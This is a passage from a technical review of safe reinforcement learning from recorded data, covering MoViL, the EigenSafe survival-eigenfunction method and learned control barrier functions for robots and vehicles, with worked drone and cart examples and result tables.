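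Much of MoViL's safety comes from the choice of runs to imitate. Its imitation policy learned only from runs that met the cost limit. On the Bullet tasks, that policy by itself had the highest reward and an average cost close to the limit. Adding the action check and fallback reduced the cost to 0.04. The fallback works best when it is used rarely, since a version that always chose the candidate with the lowest predicted cost had a lower reward and a higher cost than the full method.

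That may explain two other results. Removing the protection for states seen to survive should make MoViL more cautious, but it raised the cost and lowered the reward. On a task with a circling drone, raising p_min from 0.005 to 0.2 reduced the cost, but raising it to 0.3 increased the cost again. In both cases, extra false alarms would hand control to the backup more often, which can cause violations as well as lost reward if the backup is weak. Removing calibration also raised the cost, with little change in reward.

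### Training on a quarter of the data

On three tasks, Wang and Zhang trained the state sets and the action check on as little as 25% of the data, and reward and cost stayed roughly the same. But the imitation policy and the cost critic, which make up half of the system, still used the full log. Zheng and colleagues had earlier reduced the data for all of FISOR, to a half and then a tenth. FISOR still met the safety requirement, with somewhat weaker results, while the competing methods failed badly at a tenth.

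In both experiments, the smaller logs came from the same mixed pool of runs as the full ones. A random quarter of such a pool has about the same share of successful actions at each state, so the estimate only gets noisier. In the second theorem, this means the errors ε grow but α does not change. A log from one careful operator could have an α of zero at the states where a rescue matters most. To test that case, researchers would have to remove specific behaviour from the log, such as every hard turn near an obstacle, and then measure how many viable states MoViL loses and how many doomed ones it keeps.

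## Safety as an eigenfunction: EigenSafe

FISOR's safety score and MoViL's nested sets both divide states into those from which the system can stay safe and those from which it can't, but noise makes that division less clear. EigenSafe (Jang et al.) instead measures how quickly the probability of staying safe falls over time and how much that probability depends on the starting state.

A hypothetical drone is in either calm air or turbulence at each step until it crashes. From calm air, it stays in calm air with probability 0.95 and enters turbulence with probability 0.05. From turbulence, it returns to calm air with probability 0.30, stays in turbulence with probability 0.60 and crashes with probability 0.10. Calm air is safer, but the probability of never crashing is zero from both states. From either state, the drone has at least a 0.5% chance of crashing within two steps, so its chance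 of lasting 2k steps is at most 0.995^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

The same thing happens in any system whose chance of failing within some fixed number of steps never drops below a positive minimum. A worst-case score does no better, because every state has some sequence of random disturbances that leads to a crash. Jang and colleagues trained the discounted reachability method of Fisac and colleagues on a simulated point mass with random disturbances, and it found no safe states.

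EigenSafe summarises survival over all long horizons with one number for the policy and one function of the state. Learning the probability of surviving a fixed horizon, such as 100 steps, requires a separate function for each number of steps remaining, and the ranking of states can change with the horizon chosen.

### The survival operator and its dominant eigenpair

Let Z_t(s) be the probability that a system is still safe after t steps when it starts in state s and follows a fixed policy. To last t + 1 steps, the system has to reach some next state s′ safely and then last t more steps, so

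Z_{t+1}(s) = E[ Z_t(s′) ]

with Z equal to 0 after a failure. The right-hand side defines an operator T, which turns one function of the state into another:

(Tβ)(s) = E[ β(s′) ], with β = 0 after a failure

Applying T once to the function that equals 1 at every safe state gives the probability of surviving one step, and applying it t times gives Z_t. T takes an average but no minimum or maximum, so unlike the reachability recursion it is linear and behaves much like a matrix. In the drone example, T is a matrix with rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0.30, 0.60). The second row sums to 0.90 because the drone has a 0.10 probability of crashing from that state.

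An eigenfunction φ is a function that T merely rescales, so that Tφ = ρφ, where the number ρ is its eigenvalue. No eigenvalue can be larger than 1 in size, because an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. Suppose the constant function 1 is a sum of eigenfunctions, cφ + c₂φ₂ + …, with φ belonging to the largest eigenvalue. Each application of T multiplies each term by its own eigenvalue, which gives

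Z_t(s) = c · φ(s) · ρᵗ + c₂ · φ₂(s) · ρ₂ᵗ + …

The later terms shrink faster than the first, so for large t

Z_t(s) ≈ c · φ(s) · ρᵗ

In the dominant eigenpair (ρ, φ), the eigenvalue ρ is the long-run survival rate per step, which is the same from every starting state. The eigenfunction φ gives the relative chance of long-term survival from each state, so a system that starts where φ is 0.4 is half as likely to survive for a long time as one that starts where φ is 0.8.

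For the drone, the eigenvalues are the solutions of ρ² − 1.55ρ + 0.555 = 0, which are 0.9886 and 0.5614. If φ is 1 in calm air and x in turbulence, the top row of the matrix requires 0.95 + 0.05x = 0.9886, so x = 0.772. The constant c is about 1.027. The table compares the approximation with the exact probabilities:

| Steps | From calm air, exact | Approximate | From turbulence, exact | Approximate |
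|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.015 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.968 | 0.969 | 0.760 | 0.748 |
| 10 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 100 | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.252 | 0.252 |

After one step the approximation is poor and gives a probability above 1. By step 10 it is accurate to within 0.001. From then on, a drone that starts in turbulence is about 77% as likely to survive as one that starts in calm air, and both survival probabilities halve roughly every 60 steps.

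### When the approximation fails

Jang and colleagues prove the approximation under three conditions. The operator must be compact, every safe state must be reachable from every other safe state before a failure, and every other eigenvalue must be strictly smaller in magnitude than ρ (a spectral gap).

Compactness makes an operator on infinitely many states behave like a finite matrix, with its nonzero eigenvalues separated from one another. The operator is compact if the safe set is closed and bounded and the probability density of the next state varies continuously. Without a bounded safe set, the probability of survival may not fall at a constant rate. Suppose a walker on an endless line steps left or right with equal probability and fails on reaching 0. From position 1, the chance of lasting 100 steps is about 8%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 steps is about 0.8%. If the chance fell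 by the same factor at every step, the second figure would be smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Mathematicians have long studied a companion to the eigenfunction, the quasi-stationary distribution, which describes how the surviving systems are spread across states once that spread stops changing. *Existence and uniqueness of a quasi-stationary distribution for Markov processes* (2012) recounts van Doorn's result that, with infinitely many states, there may be no such distribution, exactly one, or a continuum of them. *Exponential convergence to quasi-stationary distribution and Q-process* (2014) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the survivors' distribution to converge to a single quasi-stationary distribution at the same exponential rate from every starting point.

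Reachability matters, for example, when a robot is in one of two rooms with no door between them. It has a 1% chance of failing at each step in one room and a 5% chance in the other. The dominant eigenvalue is 0.99, and its eigenfunction is 1 in the safer room and 0 in the other. Every position in the riskier room gets the same score as a failure, so the score can't be used to steer a robot in that room away from the stairs.

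The cart from the opening section violates this condition in another way. Its motion is noise-free, and with ρ = 1 the eigenvalue equation, like the undiscounted safety recursion, does not determine the score of a cart at rest. A function that is 1 at the resting state (1, 0) and 0 at the resting state (2, 0) satisfies the equation, although both states are safe forever. Jang and colleagues say that in a noise-free system the eigenfunction marks the largest region in which the controller can keep the system. Starting the calculation from the constant function 1 gives that eigenfunction, but the equation also has other solutions.

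Jang and colleagues argue that noise makes real robots meet the reachability condition, but their own robot experiment does not meet it, because an arm pours almonds from a bowl into a pan and the almonds never return to the bowl. If the arm stays safe permanently after finishing, ρ is 1 and φ is the probability of finishing without a failure. This φ is a useful score, but the proof does not cover this case. Champagnat and Villemonais (2017), in *General criteria for the study of quasi-stationarity*, prove that an eigenfunction exists under weaker criteria, which they apply to processes whose states form several groups, with movement between groups possible in only one direction.

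The spectral gap rules out cycles. Suppose a machine alternates strictly between two states, surviving the move out of state A with probability 0.9 and the move out of state B with probability 0.4. The eigenvalues, 0.6 and −0.6, are equal in magnitude, so there is no spectral gap. After an odd number of steps, a machine that started in A is 2.25 times as likely to have survived as one that started in B, and after an even number the two are equally likely. The eigenfunction gives a ratio of 1.5, which matches neither case.

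Even with a gap, the approximation can take a long time to become accurate. *On quantitative convergence to quasi-stationarity* (2014) gives an example of size N in which it becomes accurate only after about N² ln N steps. For N = 100, that is about 46,000 steps, whereas an episode in EigenSafe's simulated tasks lasts 200 or 400. A state's long-run rank may be a poor measure of its actual risk over so few steps.

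### The loss and its link to power iteration

To choose between actions, EigenSafe learns a version of the eigenfunction with the first action fixed, ψ(s, a). It satisfies

ρ · ψ(s, a) = E[ ψ(s′, a′) ]

where a′ is the policy's action in s′. Up to a constant, φ(s) is the average of ψ(s, a) over the policy's actions. A neural network represents ψ, while ρ is a single adjustable number. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

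- the eigenvalue residual, which is the average of [ 1(s′ is safe) · ψ(s′, a′) − ρ · ψ(s, a) ]² over the recorded transitions from safe states
- the normalisation term, (max ψ − 1)², with the maximum taken over the recorded states and actions
- an optional positivity penalty, which is the average of max{0, −ψ(s, a)}

Setting ψ = 0 everywhere makes the residual zero, but the normalisation term excludes this useless solution. Non-dominant eigenpairs also make the residual zero, such as the eigenvalue 0.5614 with the function (1, −7.77) in the drone example. Jang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, every real eigenfunction other than the dominant one takes both positive and negative values, so the positivity penalty pushes training away from all of them.

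Minimizing the loss approximates power iteration, which finds a matrix's dominant eigenpair by repeatedly applying the matrix to a vector and rescaling the result. Starting from (1, 1), the drone's matrix gives (1, 0.9), then after rescaling (1, 0.844), (1, 0.813) and (1, 0.795), and the second number settles at 0.772. Each pass multiplies the relative size of the unwanted component by 0.5614/0.9886, or about 0.57. EigenSafe treats ψ(s′, a′) as a fixed target during each update, so fitting ψ(s, a) to that target divided by ρ is approximately one pass of power iteration.

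This repetition replaces the discount factor, which other methods use to get a single solution. Power iteration provably converges when the operator is exact and has a spectral gap. Jang and colleagues report experiments, but do not prove convergence, for a neural network that changes only slightly at each update.

The eigenpair measures the safety of whichever policy supplies a′ in the residual. If that is the policy in training, the network has to score unrecorded actions, as in Recovery RL. If a′ is the next recorded action, the eigenpair describes the behaviour policy and gives the same kind of false alarms as the behaviour value V^β. Unlike the expectile loss, neither choice targets the best recorded actions.

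### September 2025: an eigenpair and a backup policy from fixed data

In the September 2025 version, Jang and colleagues learned the eigenpair and a backup policy π together from a fixed data set. Training alternates between fitting ρ and ψ to the current policy, which chooses a′, and adjusting the policy to raise the average of ψ(s, π(s)) over the recorded states.

If the scores are exact, there is a good argument that this improves the backup. Suppose φ is scaled so that φ(s) equals the average of ψ(s, a) over the current policy's actions, and a new policy chooses, in every state, an action whose ψ(s, a) is at least φ(s). By the eigenvalue equation, the expected φ at the next state is ρ · ψ(s, a), which is at least ρ · φ(s). After t steps, the expected φ is therefore at least ρᵗ · φ(s). This means the probability of survival under the new policy cannot fall faster than ρᵗ, so the new policy's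 eigenvalue is at least ρ.

For example, suppose the drone can also climb sharply when it meets turbulence. Climbing returns it to calm air with probability 0.50 and leaves it in turbulence with probability 0.35, but the drone crashes with probability 0.15. Climbing scores (0.50 + 0.35 × 0.772) / 0.9886 = 0.779, compared with 0.772 for holding course, so the backup switches to climbing. The eigenvalue rises from 0.9886 to 0.9891, and the chance of lasting 100 steps from turbulence rises from 25.2% to 26.6%. However, climbing gives the drone a lower chance of survival over the first six steps, so holding course would be better if it were about to land.

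The argument requires that no state gets worse, but training raises only an average over the recorded states, so some states can still get worse. Jang and colleagues state on a conference poster that maximising ψ gives the safest backup policy possible, but this would require exact scores and a complete search over policies.

The safety filter switches to the backup when ψ(s, a) is below a threshold. If the largest value of φ is 1, the backup's chance of lasting t steps from s is at least ρᵗ · φ(s), because φ is 0 after a failure. For the drone at step 100, this lower bound is 0.318 from calm air and 0.245 from turbulence, just below the true values.

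That bound applies to a system the backup controls from then on, but a switching filter usually hands control back to the task policy. Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.7 and the task policy always flies from calm air straight into turbulence, then holds course there. Entering turbulence scores 0.772 / 0.9886 = 0.781 and holding course scores 0.772, so the filter always allows both and the backup never acts. The filtered drone has an eigenvalue of 0.9245 instead of 0.9886, and its chance of lasting 100 steps is about 0.04%, compared with 33% under the backup. Each decision reduces the drone's long-run chance of survival by only about a fifth, but the reductions compound. This particular failure can't be predicted from the backup's eigenvalue, though a higher threshold would prevent it.

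### Eigenvalues above 1

Jang and colleagues tested this version on two small systems and two standard simulated robots. The small systems were a point mass on a line, controlled through its acceleration, and a noisy version of the Dubins car. For the point mass with random disturbances, the learned eigenvalue was 0.9652, so the chance of survival halves about every 20 steps. Without disturbances, the learned eigenvalue was 1.0042, although the true value is 1. For the Dubins car, it was 1.0019.

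An eigenvalue above 1 would mean that the chance of having survived increases over time. At 1.0042, it would grow by half over 100 steps. Jang and colleagues attribute such values to false optimism in the search for a better backup. This optimism raises the eigenvalue because the normalisation term keeps the largest ψ near 1, which stops the scores from rising without limit. If the next action's score is on average 0.5% too high, ρ has to increase by about 0.5% to match.

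An eigenvalue above 1 is thus a sign that the scores are too optimistic. This check misses overestimates that stay below 1, and even a small one can greatly understate how often the system fails. If the true eigenvalue is 0.995, the system fails about once in 200 steps. An error of 0.0042 raises the estimate to 0.9992, which implies about one failure in 1,250 steps.

The filter only compares ψ with its threshold, so it can still work when ρ is too high. If the network overrates all next actions by the same percentage, only ρ changes and the ranking stays correct. But the network is more likely to overrate some actions more than others, which also changes the ranking and biases the backup toward those actions.

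For the robots, Jang and colleagues trained on one million transitions from a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah and five million from a lunar lander. The filter had to correct random inputs to keep the half-cheetah upright or stop it from running backwards, and to keep the lander from crashing or flying away. Training stabilized in all four repetitions, and they attribute much of this stability to the fixed data set. However, the eigenvalues often ended above 1, which is incorrect.

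The training data for the two small systems were states and actions sampled uniformly across the whole safe set, so hard braking near the boundary appeared as often as gentle braking far from it. Like MoViL's test on the Dubins car, these tests show only whether the method can find the right function when the data cover the boundary well.

### February 2026: learning online and filtering a robot arm

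The February 2026 version, which appeared at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference that July, has no separate backup policy. Jang and colleagues now argue that a switching filter offers no principled way to balance safety against performance. They use the eigenpair in two other ways, only one of which involves learning from a fixed log.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, a single policy seeks reward while keeping its own eigenvalue at or above a target ρ₀. This closes the gap in the drone example, since the eigenvalue now belongs to the policy that flies the drone. A policy that flew into turbulence at every chance would have an eigenvalue of 0.9245 and miss any strict target. The eigenvalue depends on the whole policy, so there is no simple way to adjust one action to raise it. Jang and colleagues therefore train with a condition on each recorded transition:

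E[ ψ(s′, a′) ] ≥ ρ₀ · ψ(s, a)

For an exact eigenfunction, the left side equals ρ · ψ(s, a), so the condition holds everywhere precisely when ρ ≥ ρ₀. Training adds any shortfall to the policy's objective as a penalty with an adjustable weight. The target ρ₀ has to be very close to 1, because even an eigenvalue of 0.9 means failure within a few dozen steps. EigenSafe sets it to exactly 1. Most noisy systems cannot reach this value, so their policies never fully satisfy the constraint and the penalty keeps pushing them towards safety.

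Jang and colleagues compared EigenSafe with an ordinary reinforcement learner and two safe ones, RESPO and EFPPO, on four simulated tasks. A half-cheetah had to keep its body low, a hopping robot had to keep its body high, a lander had to stay within limits on speed, tilt and position, and a four-legged robot had to carry a ball on a plate. EigenSafe gave the best balance between reward and time to the first failure on all four. They attribute this to its more accurate safety score, but the methods also train their policies differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the score's contribution. All training was online, and the simulated robots failed during it.

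The other use is much closer to learning from logs. People steered a real robot arm by remote control to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. The log held 150 successful attempts and 203 failures, in which the arm spilled almonds or hit something. The researchers made sure that the log included at least 50 recordings of each of four kinds of failure, such as spilling after a poor grasp or missing the pan. Each state consisted of 776 numbers, which combined the arm's position, the state of its gripper, and a pretrained network's encoding of images from two cameras.

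The researchers trained an imitation policy on all the recordings and learned ψ with the next recorded action as a′. At each step, the policy proposed 50 actions, the filter ranked them by ψ, and the arm executed the action at a chosen rank. They tested the 1st, 10th, 25th, 40th and 50th ranks, with 20 attempts each. Apart from the 1st, higher-ranked actions led to more successes and fewer spills and collisions. The 10th did best, and it also beat a policy trained only on the successful recordings. In one unfiltered attempt, the score dropped when the arm gripped the bowl badly, well before the almonds spilled.

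The top-ranked action did worse because the highest score is the most likely to be a mistake. Suppose each proposal has a 2% chance of being an odd movement that no operator made, and the network overrates such movements. With 50 proposals per step, about 64% of steps would include at least one odd movement, which would rank first. An odd movement would almost never rank tenth, because that would require at least ten of them in the same batch. Jang and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms, saying that the highest-ranked action is more likely to lie outside the recorded data.

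Taking the 10th action is a crude remedy because it passes over nine actions that may really be safer. The best position also depends on how often the network makes such errors, and an engineer can learn that only by running the robot. Twenty attempts are few for comparing positions. If one position succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 68% to 99%.

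This filter can choose only among the policy's own proposals. If all 50 would spill the almonds, the arm will spill them, because the filter has no threshold and no backup controller. The scores also reflect how the recorded operators would continue after the chosen action, and more than half of the recordings end in failure. The scores would therefore be too pessimistic for an operator who could easily save a poor grasp, and the same grasp would score higher if fewer recordings ended in failure.

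### A version with a convergence proof

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, November 2026) presents an algorithm that maximises the same eigenvalue and provably converges when there are finitely many states and actions. An emergency controller and a regular controller act together at every step. The emergency controller chooses the action with the best long-run survival, assuming the regular controller acts to minimise it.

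The algorithm keeps a table with one score for each combination of state, regular action and emergency action. After each step, it moves the relevant score towards the best worst-case score at the next state divided by the score of one fixed entry in the table, or towards 0 after a failure. This division is the rescaling step of power iteration. With probability 1, the table converges to the correct scores and the fixed entry converges to the best eigenvalue. If some emergency controller can rule out failure whatever the regular controller does, the final controller also rules it out. This guarantee does not cover training or any policy taken from a table that has not yet converged.

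The proof requires the system to keep trying every combination in the table, without any combination's share of the steps shrinking to zero. A fixed log cannot meet this condition, and a physical machine could meet it only by failing repeatedly. Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid and on a simulated car.

The regular controller reduces the average cost of the task in a modified process, which describes only the runs that survive indefinitely. Each transition probability in this process is the original probability multiplied by φ(s′) / (ρ · φ(s)). For the drone, the probability of entering turbulence from calm air becomes 0.05 × 0.772 / 0.9886, or about 0.039, and the probability of a crash becomes zero. A log of only long, intact flights looks much like this process, so it understates how often the drone meets turbulence and contains no evidence that turbulence can be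 fatal.

### Failure labels and unfamiliar states

EigenSafe can learn nothing from a log in which no recorded transition ends in failure. Setting ψ = 1 everywhere and ρ = 1 makes all three terms of the loss zero, so the model can fit the data perfectly while rating every action in every state as completely safe. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fundamentally relies on failure labels.

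Failures also have to be common enough to stand out from the network's errors. Suppose a careful operator's system has an eigenvalue of 0.9999, or about one failure in 10,000 steps. A million recorded steps would contain around 100 failures, and counting them would give the overall rate to within about 10%. But an error of 0.0042 in the learned eigenvalue, like the one for the noise-free point mass, would be 42 times the failure rate. The learned eigenvalue would be nearly useless, and the count would measure overall safety better. The eigenfunction would still show where the risk lies, but the network would have to learn it from about 100 failures.

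EigenSafe can also overrate unfamiliar states, because its loss covers only recorded transitions and nothing in it lowers the score of a state or action missing from the log. If the nearest recorded states are safe, an unrecorded cliff edge can score close to 1. Jang and colleagues write that the method may fail to distinguish safe regions from poorly covered ones, especially when it learns offline. They leave for future work a penalty near the edge of the data, like those some barrier methods already use.

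Until then, protection has to come from how an engineer uses the score. The robot arm's filter scored only actions proposed by an imitation policy, which mostly stay near the recorded ones, and even among these the top-ranked action was unreliable. The 2025 backup had less protection because it searched for the highest-scoring action without any term to keep it near the data. On an ordinary log with large gaps, that search would tend to pick actions that fall in the gaps.

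## Barrier functions learned from recorded data

The 2025 version of EigenSafe handed full control to a backup whenever the score fell below a threshold. A control barrier function allows a gentler filter, which changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep the system safe. The function, B(s), is nonnegative on a safe set and negative outside it, and from every state in the set, some allowed action can keep B from falling too fast. Engineers traditionally derive barriers by hand from the equations of motion, but several newer methods train a network on recorded data instead.

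### The barrier condition and the smallest correction

Barrier filters usually assume that the motion is linear in the action:

ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a

Here ṡ is the rate at which the state changes, f(s) is the drift without any input, and g(s) is the effect of the action. RLBUS needs the same form. The rate of change of B is its slope ∇B times ṡ, and the barrier condition limits how fast B may fall:

∇B(s) · [ f(s) + g(s)a ] + αB(s) ≥ 0

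where α is a positive number. Deep inside the safe set, B is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary B is zero and may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the set and always meets the condition stays there.

At each moment, the filter finds the action a that minimises ‖a − a_task‖² among the allowed actions that meet the condition, where a_task is the task policy's proposal. The condition is linear in a, so this is a quadratic program, which computers solve very fast. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) put the speed at about a thousand solutions per second in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*. The corrected action is the fallback, so there is no separate backup policy.

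Suppose the cart now moves continuously, and its braking strength a, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which it loses speed. At full braking it needs v²/2 units of distance to stop, so B = d − v²/2 is a barrier. B changes at the rate −v(1 − a), and with α = 1 the condition becomes a ≥ 1 − B/v. If the task policy always coasts, the filter lets the cart coast at (4, 2), brakes at half strength at (3, 2) and brakes fully at (2, 2). A switching filter with an exact score and a threshold of zero would let the cart coast until (2, 2) and then brake fully.

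### Why correct signs are not enough

A switching filter works if the score has the right sign. The correcting optimisation also uses the slope of B to decide which way to change the action, and a network can get every sign right but the slope wrong. For example, adding a ripple of 0.1 · sin(30v) to the cart's barrier changes B by at most 0.1, but changes its slope with respect to speed by up to 3. At some speeds near v = 2 this reverses the slope, so braking appears to make the cart less safe.

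Slopes can also vanish when a network is trained to label states as safe or unsafe, because its output tends to be nearly flat except in a thin layer at the boundary. Suppose the network outputs tanh(50B) for the cart. At B = 0.15, the output is almost exactly 1 and its slope is almost 0, so the condition allows coasting. If the filter checks ten times a second, coasting at v = 2 lowers B by 0.2 before the next check. B is then −0.05, and the cart can no longer stop.

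Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, relate this problem to the safety margin. Let L_ℓ and L_V be the steepest slopes of the margin ℓ and of the discounted safety value V, and let L_f measure how far apart two nearby states can move in one step. If γL_f is below 1, they prove that

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

This upper bound shows that a smooth margin is sufficient for a smooth value, but not that it is necessary. The theorem also covers few systems, since at γ = 0.99 it requires L_f to be below about 1.01. A grid calculation for a simulated car gives more direct evidence. With a margin from a classifier, all the sampled actions had similarly high scores, while with a smooth margin about half scored as less safe.

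The remedy is a training penalty that keeps the slope of the margin moderate, using the same safe-or-unsafe labels. A real robot arm that had to lift a bag without spilling its contents succeeded safely in 38% of attempts with a switching filter and 80% with the new filter. The new filter also learned from the task policy's actions, so the smoother margin may account for only part of the gain.

### Limits on the action

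A barrier is valid only for a particular range of actions. If the cart's brake reaches only half strength, the cart needs v² units to stop, and d − v²/2 is no longer a barrier. At (4, 2) the cart has just enough room to stop if it brakes at once, but the old condition still allows coasting. The optimisation keeps finding solutions until the cart reaches (3, 2), and by then the cart no longer has enough room to stop.

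When no allowed action meets the condition, the quadratic program has no solution and the filter needs some other rule. Tayal and colleagues add a slack variable δ to the left side of the condition and a penalty λδ² to the quantity being minimised, so a solution always exists. They report that δ stayed close to zero in their experiments. The relaxed program uses a little slack whenever it corrects an action, even if a fully safe action exists. With λ = 100, for example, it would brake the original cart at (3, 2) by 0.499 instead of 0.5.

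Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, use simpler rules. In one navigation task, they ignore the speed limit in the optimisation and then rescale the resulting action to the maximum speed, after which it may no longer meet the condition. Taken literally, their formula also speeds up an action that the filter has just slowed down.

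### Learning from safe demonstrations alone

The method of Castañeda and colleagues needs no recorded failures. Its log contains only safe demonstrations, and the barrier's task is to keep the system close to them. Training minimises a weighted sum of three averages, each with its own small positive constant ε:

- max{0, ε − B(s)} over recorded states, which makes B positive there
- max{0, ε + B(s̃)} over stand-ins s̃ for unsafe states, which makes B negative there
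- max{0, ε − ∇B(s) · [ f(s) + g(s)a ] − αB(s)} over recorded pairs of state and action, which enforces the barrier condition

To create the stand-ins, the researchers train a policy to imitate the demonstrations. The policy gives a probability density over actions in each state. From each recorded state, they draw random actions, keep those whose density is below a threshold, and use a learned model of f and g to predict the state one step later. They treat these predicted states as unsafe during training. Because the model looks only one step ahead, the stand-ins lie just outside the data, where they most affect where the boundary is learned.

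The third term covers every recorded action, not just those of one policy, so the filter permits as large a set of actions as the log allows.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the method in two simulations with small camera images as the only input. In the first, a round robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle, and the log contained 5,000 two-second clips of random movement without a collision. In the second, a car drove around a square corridor, and the log contained 450 five-second clips of a person driving. The task policies ignored safety and sent the robot straight toward its goal and the car straight ahead. The table shows the share of time spent in collision (or, for the robot, outside the room) and the total squared change that each filter made to the actions.

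| Filter | Robot, time in collision | Robot, change | Car, time in collision | Car, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 0 | 81.00% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.28% | 109 | 1.56% | 278 |
| Unlikely actions blocked, strictest setting | 2.48% | 189 | 8.78% | 751 |
| Uncertain predictions blocked, best setting | 42.88% | 53 | 78.60% | 43 |

The method in the third row used the same imitation policy as the barrier and also had access to the true state, but it collided more often and interfered more. Blocking actions one at a time does not prevent a series of individually plausible actions from leading into a wall.

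The method depends on two assumptions about the log. The first is that the demonstrations contain no states from which a crash is unavoidable. A clip of the cart that ends at (1, 2), just before the crash, shows no collision, so training would label every state in it safe. Checking for collisions was enough in the first test because the robot could change its velocity instantly. For a machine with momentum, someone would have to check how each clip would have continued.

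The other assumption is that unlikely actions lead to unsafe states. If careful drivers always brake gently, an emergency stop is unlikely, so the state it leads to is labeled unsafe. If another recording passes through the same state, the labels contradict each other. Tabbara and Sibai found this problem in their navigation task, where the recorded paths lay close together. With their version of the in-distribution barrier as a filter, an imitation policy reached the goal in only about 10% of runs, compared with 96% without a filter. They also tried treating every randomly chosen action as unlikely. On a swimming task, this raised the average cost from 1.49 to 6.92 times the limit.

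*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) learns a barrier function from expert trajectories that don't include actions, but the robot also has to practise online.

### A penalty borrowed from conservative Q-learning

Tabbara and Sibai use logs that contain both safe and unsafe states, each with a label. Their loss keeps the three terms above, with real unsafe states in place of the stand-ins, and adds three more:

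- a descent term, which requires recorded actions that lead to an unsafe state to violate the barrier condition
- a smoothness term, the average of |B(s′) − B(s)|
- a conservative term, the average over safe states of η · ln Σ exp( B(s̃) / η )

The sum in the conservative term runs over the states s̃ that a learned model predicts after randomly chosen actions. This expression is a soft maximum, so training pushes the highest scores down hardest. With η = 0.7 and two predicted states that score 1.0 and 0.2, the first receives about 76% of the downward push.

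The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the scores of unrecorded actions and raises those of recorded ones. Tabbara and Sibai's penalty lowers the scores of sampled states but does not raise those of recorded ones. In their camera-based task, a version that also raised the recorded scores collided in 46.7% of runs on average, compared with 1.3% for their standard version.

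Unlike a hard label, this penalty can be outweighed. If a predicted state is also a recorded safe state, the first term of the loss pushes its score back up. That term doesn't apply to unrecorded states, so an unrecorded rescue still looks worse than it is, as it does with FASP.

They tested the barrier on two navigation tasks, one with positions as input and one with overhead images, and on two speed-limit tasks from DSRL with a swimming and a hopping robot. The table shows averages over several task policies. For navigation, it gives the share of runs that reached the goal and the share with a collision. The last two columns give normalised reward and cost, with a cost limit of 20.

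| Filter | Navigation | Navigation from images | Swimmer | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% / 14.1% | 95.0% / 29.0% | 0.32 / 1.49 | 0.29 / 0.74 |
| Barrier without the penalty | 93.5% / 0% | 60.0% / 14.0% | 0.26 / 2.34 | 0.27 / 0.39 |
| Conservative barrier | 93.1% / 0% | 79.3% / 1.3% | 0.30 / 0.59 | 0.28 / 0.31 |
| In-distribution barrier | 5.8% / 34.5% | 96.0% / 34.7% | 0.39 / 5.10 | 0.35 / 2.23 |

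The penalty made no difference in the simple navigation task, where the barrier without it already prevented every collision. It helped most with images and on the swimmer, where the barrier without it had a higher average cost than no filter. The navigation averages for the filters include a third task policy, which heads straight for the goal and is not included in the first row's averages.

The choice of task policy mattered at least as much as the filter. Without a filter, a policy that imitated only safe runs had a reward of 0.43 and a cost of 0.12 on the swimmer, and 0.57 and 0.03 on the hopper, better than any average in the table. Adding the conservative barrier lowered its cost to 0.03 on the swimmer but raised it slightly, to 0.05, on the hopper. One other policy stayed above the cost limit on both tasks even with the barrier. FISOR had almost no cost or reward on either task.

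The results are also better than a team could expect with a log alone. On the two speed-limit tasks, Tabbara and Sibai picked the best penalty settings and training checkpoints for each barrier, presumably from test runs. No experiment used all six terms of the loss, since each left out the descent term, the smoothness term or both.

A more basic weakness is that the labels describe only the present. At (1, 2) the cart has not yet hit the wall, so its label is "safe" and the first term makes B positive there. The descent term requires B to fall steeply as the cart rolls on, but B can do so and still be positive at (1, 2). The network therefore cannot learn from the loss that a crash is unavoidable from (1, 2), let alone from (3, 3). In the navigation tasks an agent could stop instantly, so nearly every state that was safe at present was also viable. Tabbara and Sibai accept that a recursion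 like the one in reachability analysis may be needed when the data lack suitable labels.

### V-OCBF: passing safety backwards

V-OCBF adds that recursion. Its log needs a signed margin ℓ(s) for each state, such as the distance to an obstacle, which carries more information than a label. For each recorded transition, training computes the target

y = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), B(s′) }

and minimises the same expectile loss as FISOR, with u = y − B(s). A crash lowers B at the state before it, then at the state before that, while the expectile favours the better recorded outcomes. Unlike FISOR, V-OCBF learns a single function of the state and no Q.

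As in FISOR, training never scores an unrecorded action. But training also doesn't lower B away from the data, so the correcting optimisation can pick an action that leads to a state where the value of B is a guess. The two earlier barriers penalise such states, but they also raise more false alarms.

The correction also requires the dynamics terms f and g, which the log does not contain. Tayal and colleagues estimate them by fitting a network to the recorded transitions, minimising the squared error of its one-step predictions. V-OCBF uses this network only at run time, so training the barrier function remains model-free.

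### The vehicle test

The main test used a Dubins car in a square area with a round obstacle in the middle. The recorded data consisted of 1,500 runs with random steering. The task policy for the barrier methods imitated this steering, so it had not learned to avoid the obstacle. Each method controlled the car for 500 episodes with each of five random seeds. The last column gives the estimated share of all starting states from which the car stays safe, based on more than 100,000 simulated runs.

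| Method | Safe episodes | Reward | Safe-set volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no filter | 48.92% | 20.45 | 42.51% |
| BEAR-Lag (limits expected cost) | 65.12% | 13.85 | 58.21% |
| COptiDICE (limits expected cost) | 68.91% | 15.33 | 62.32% |
| Imitation + barrier fitted to demonstrations | 92.48% | 44.61 | 81.92% |
| Imitation + in-distribution barrier | 92.87% | 48.23 | 83.32% |
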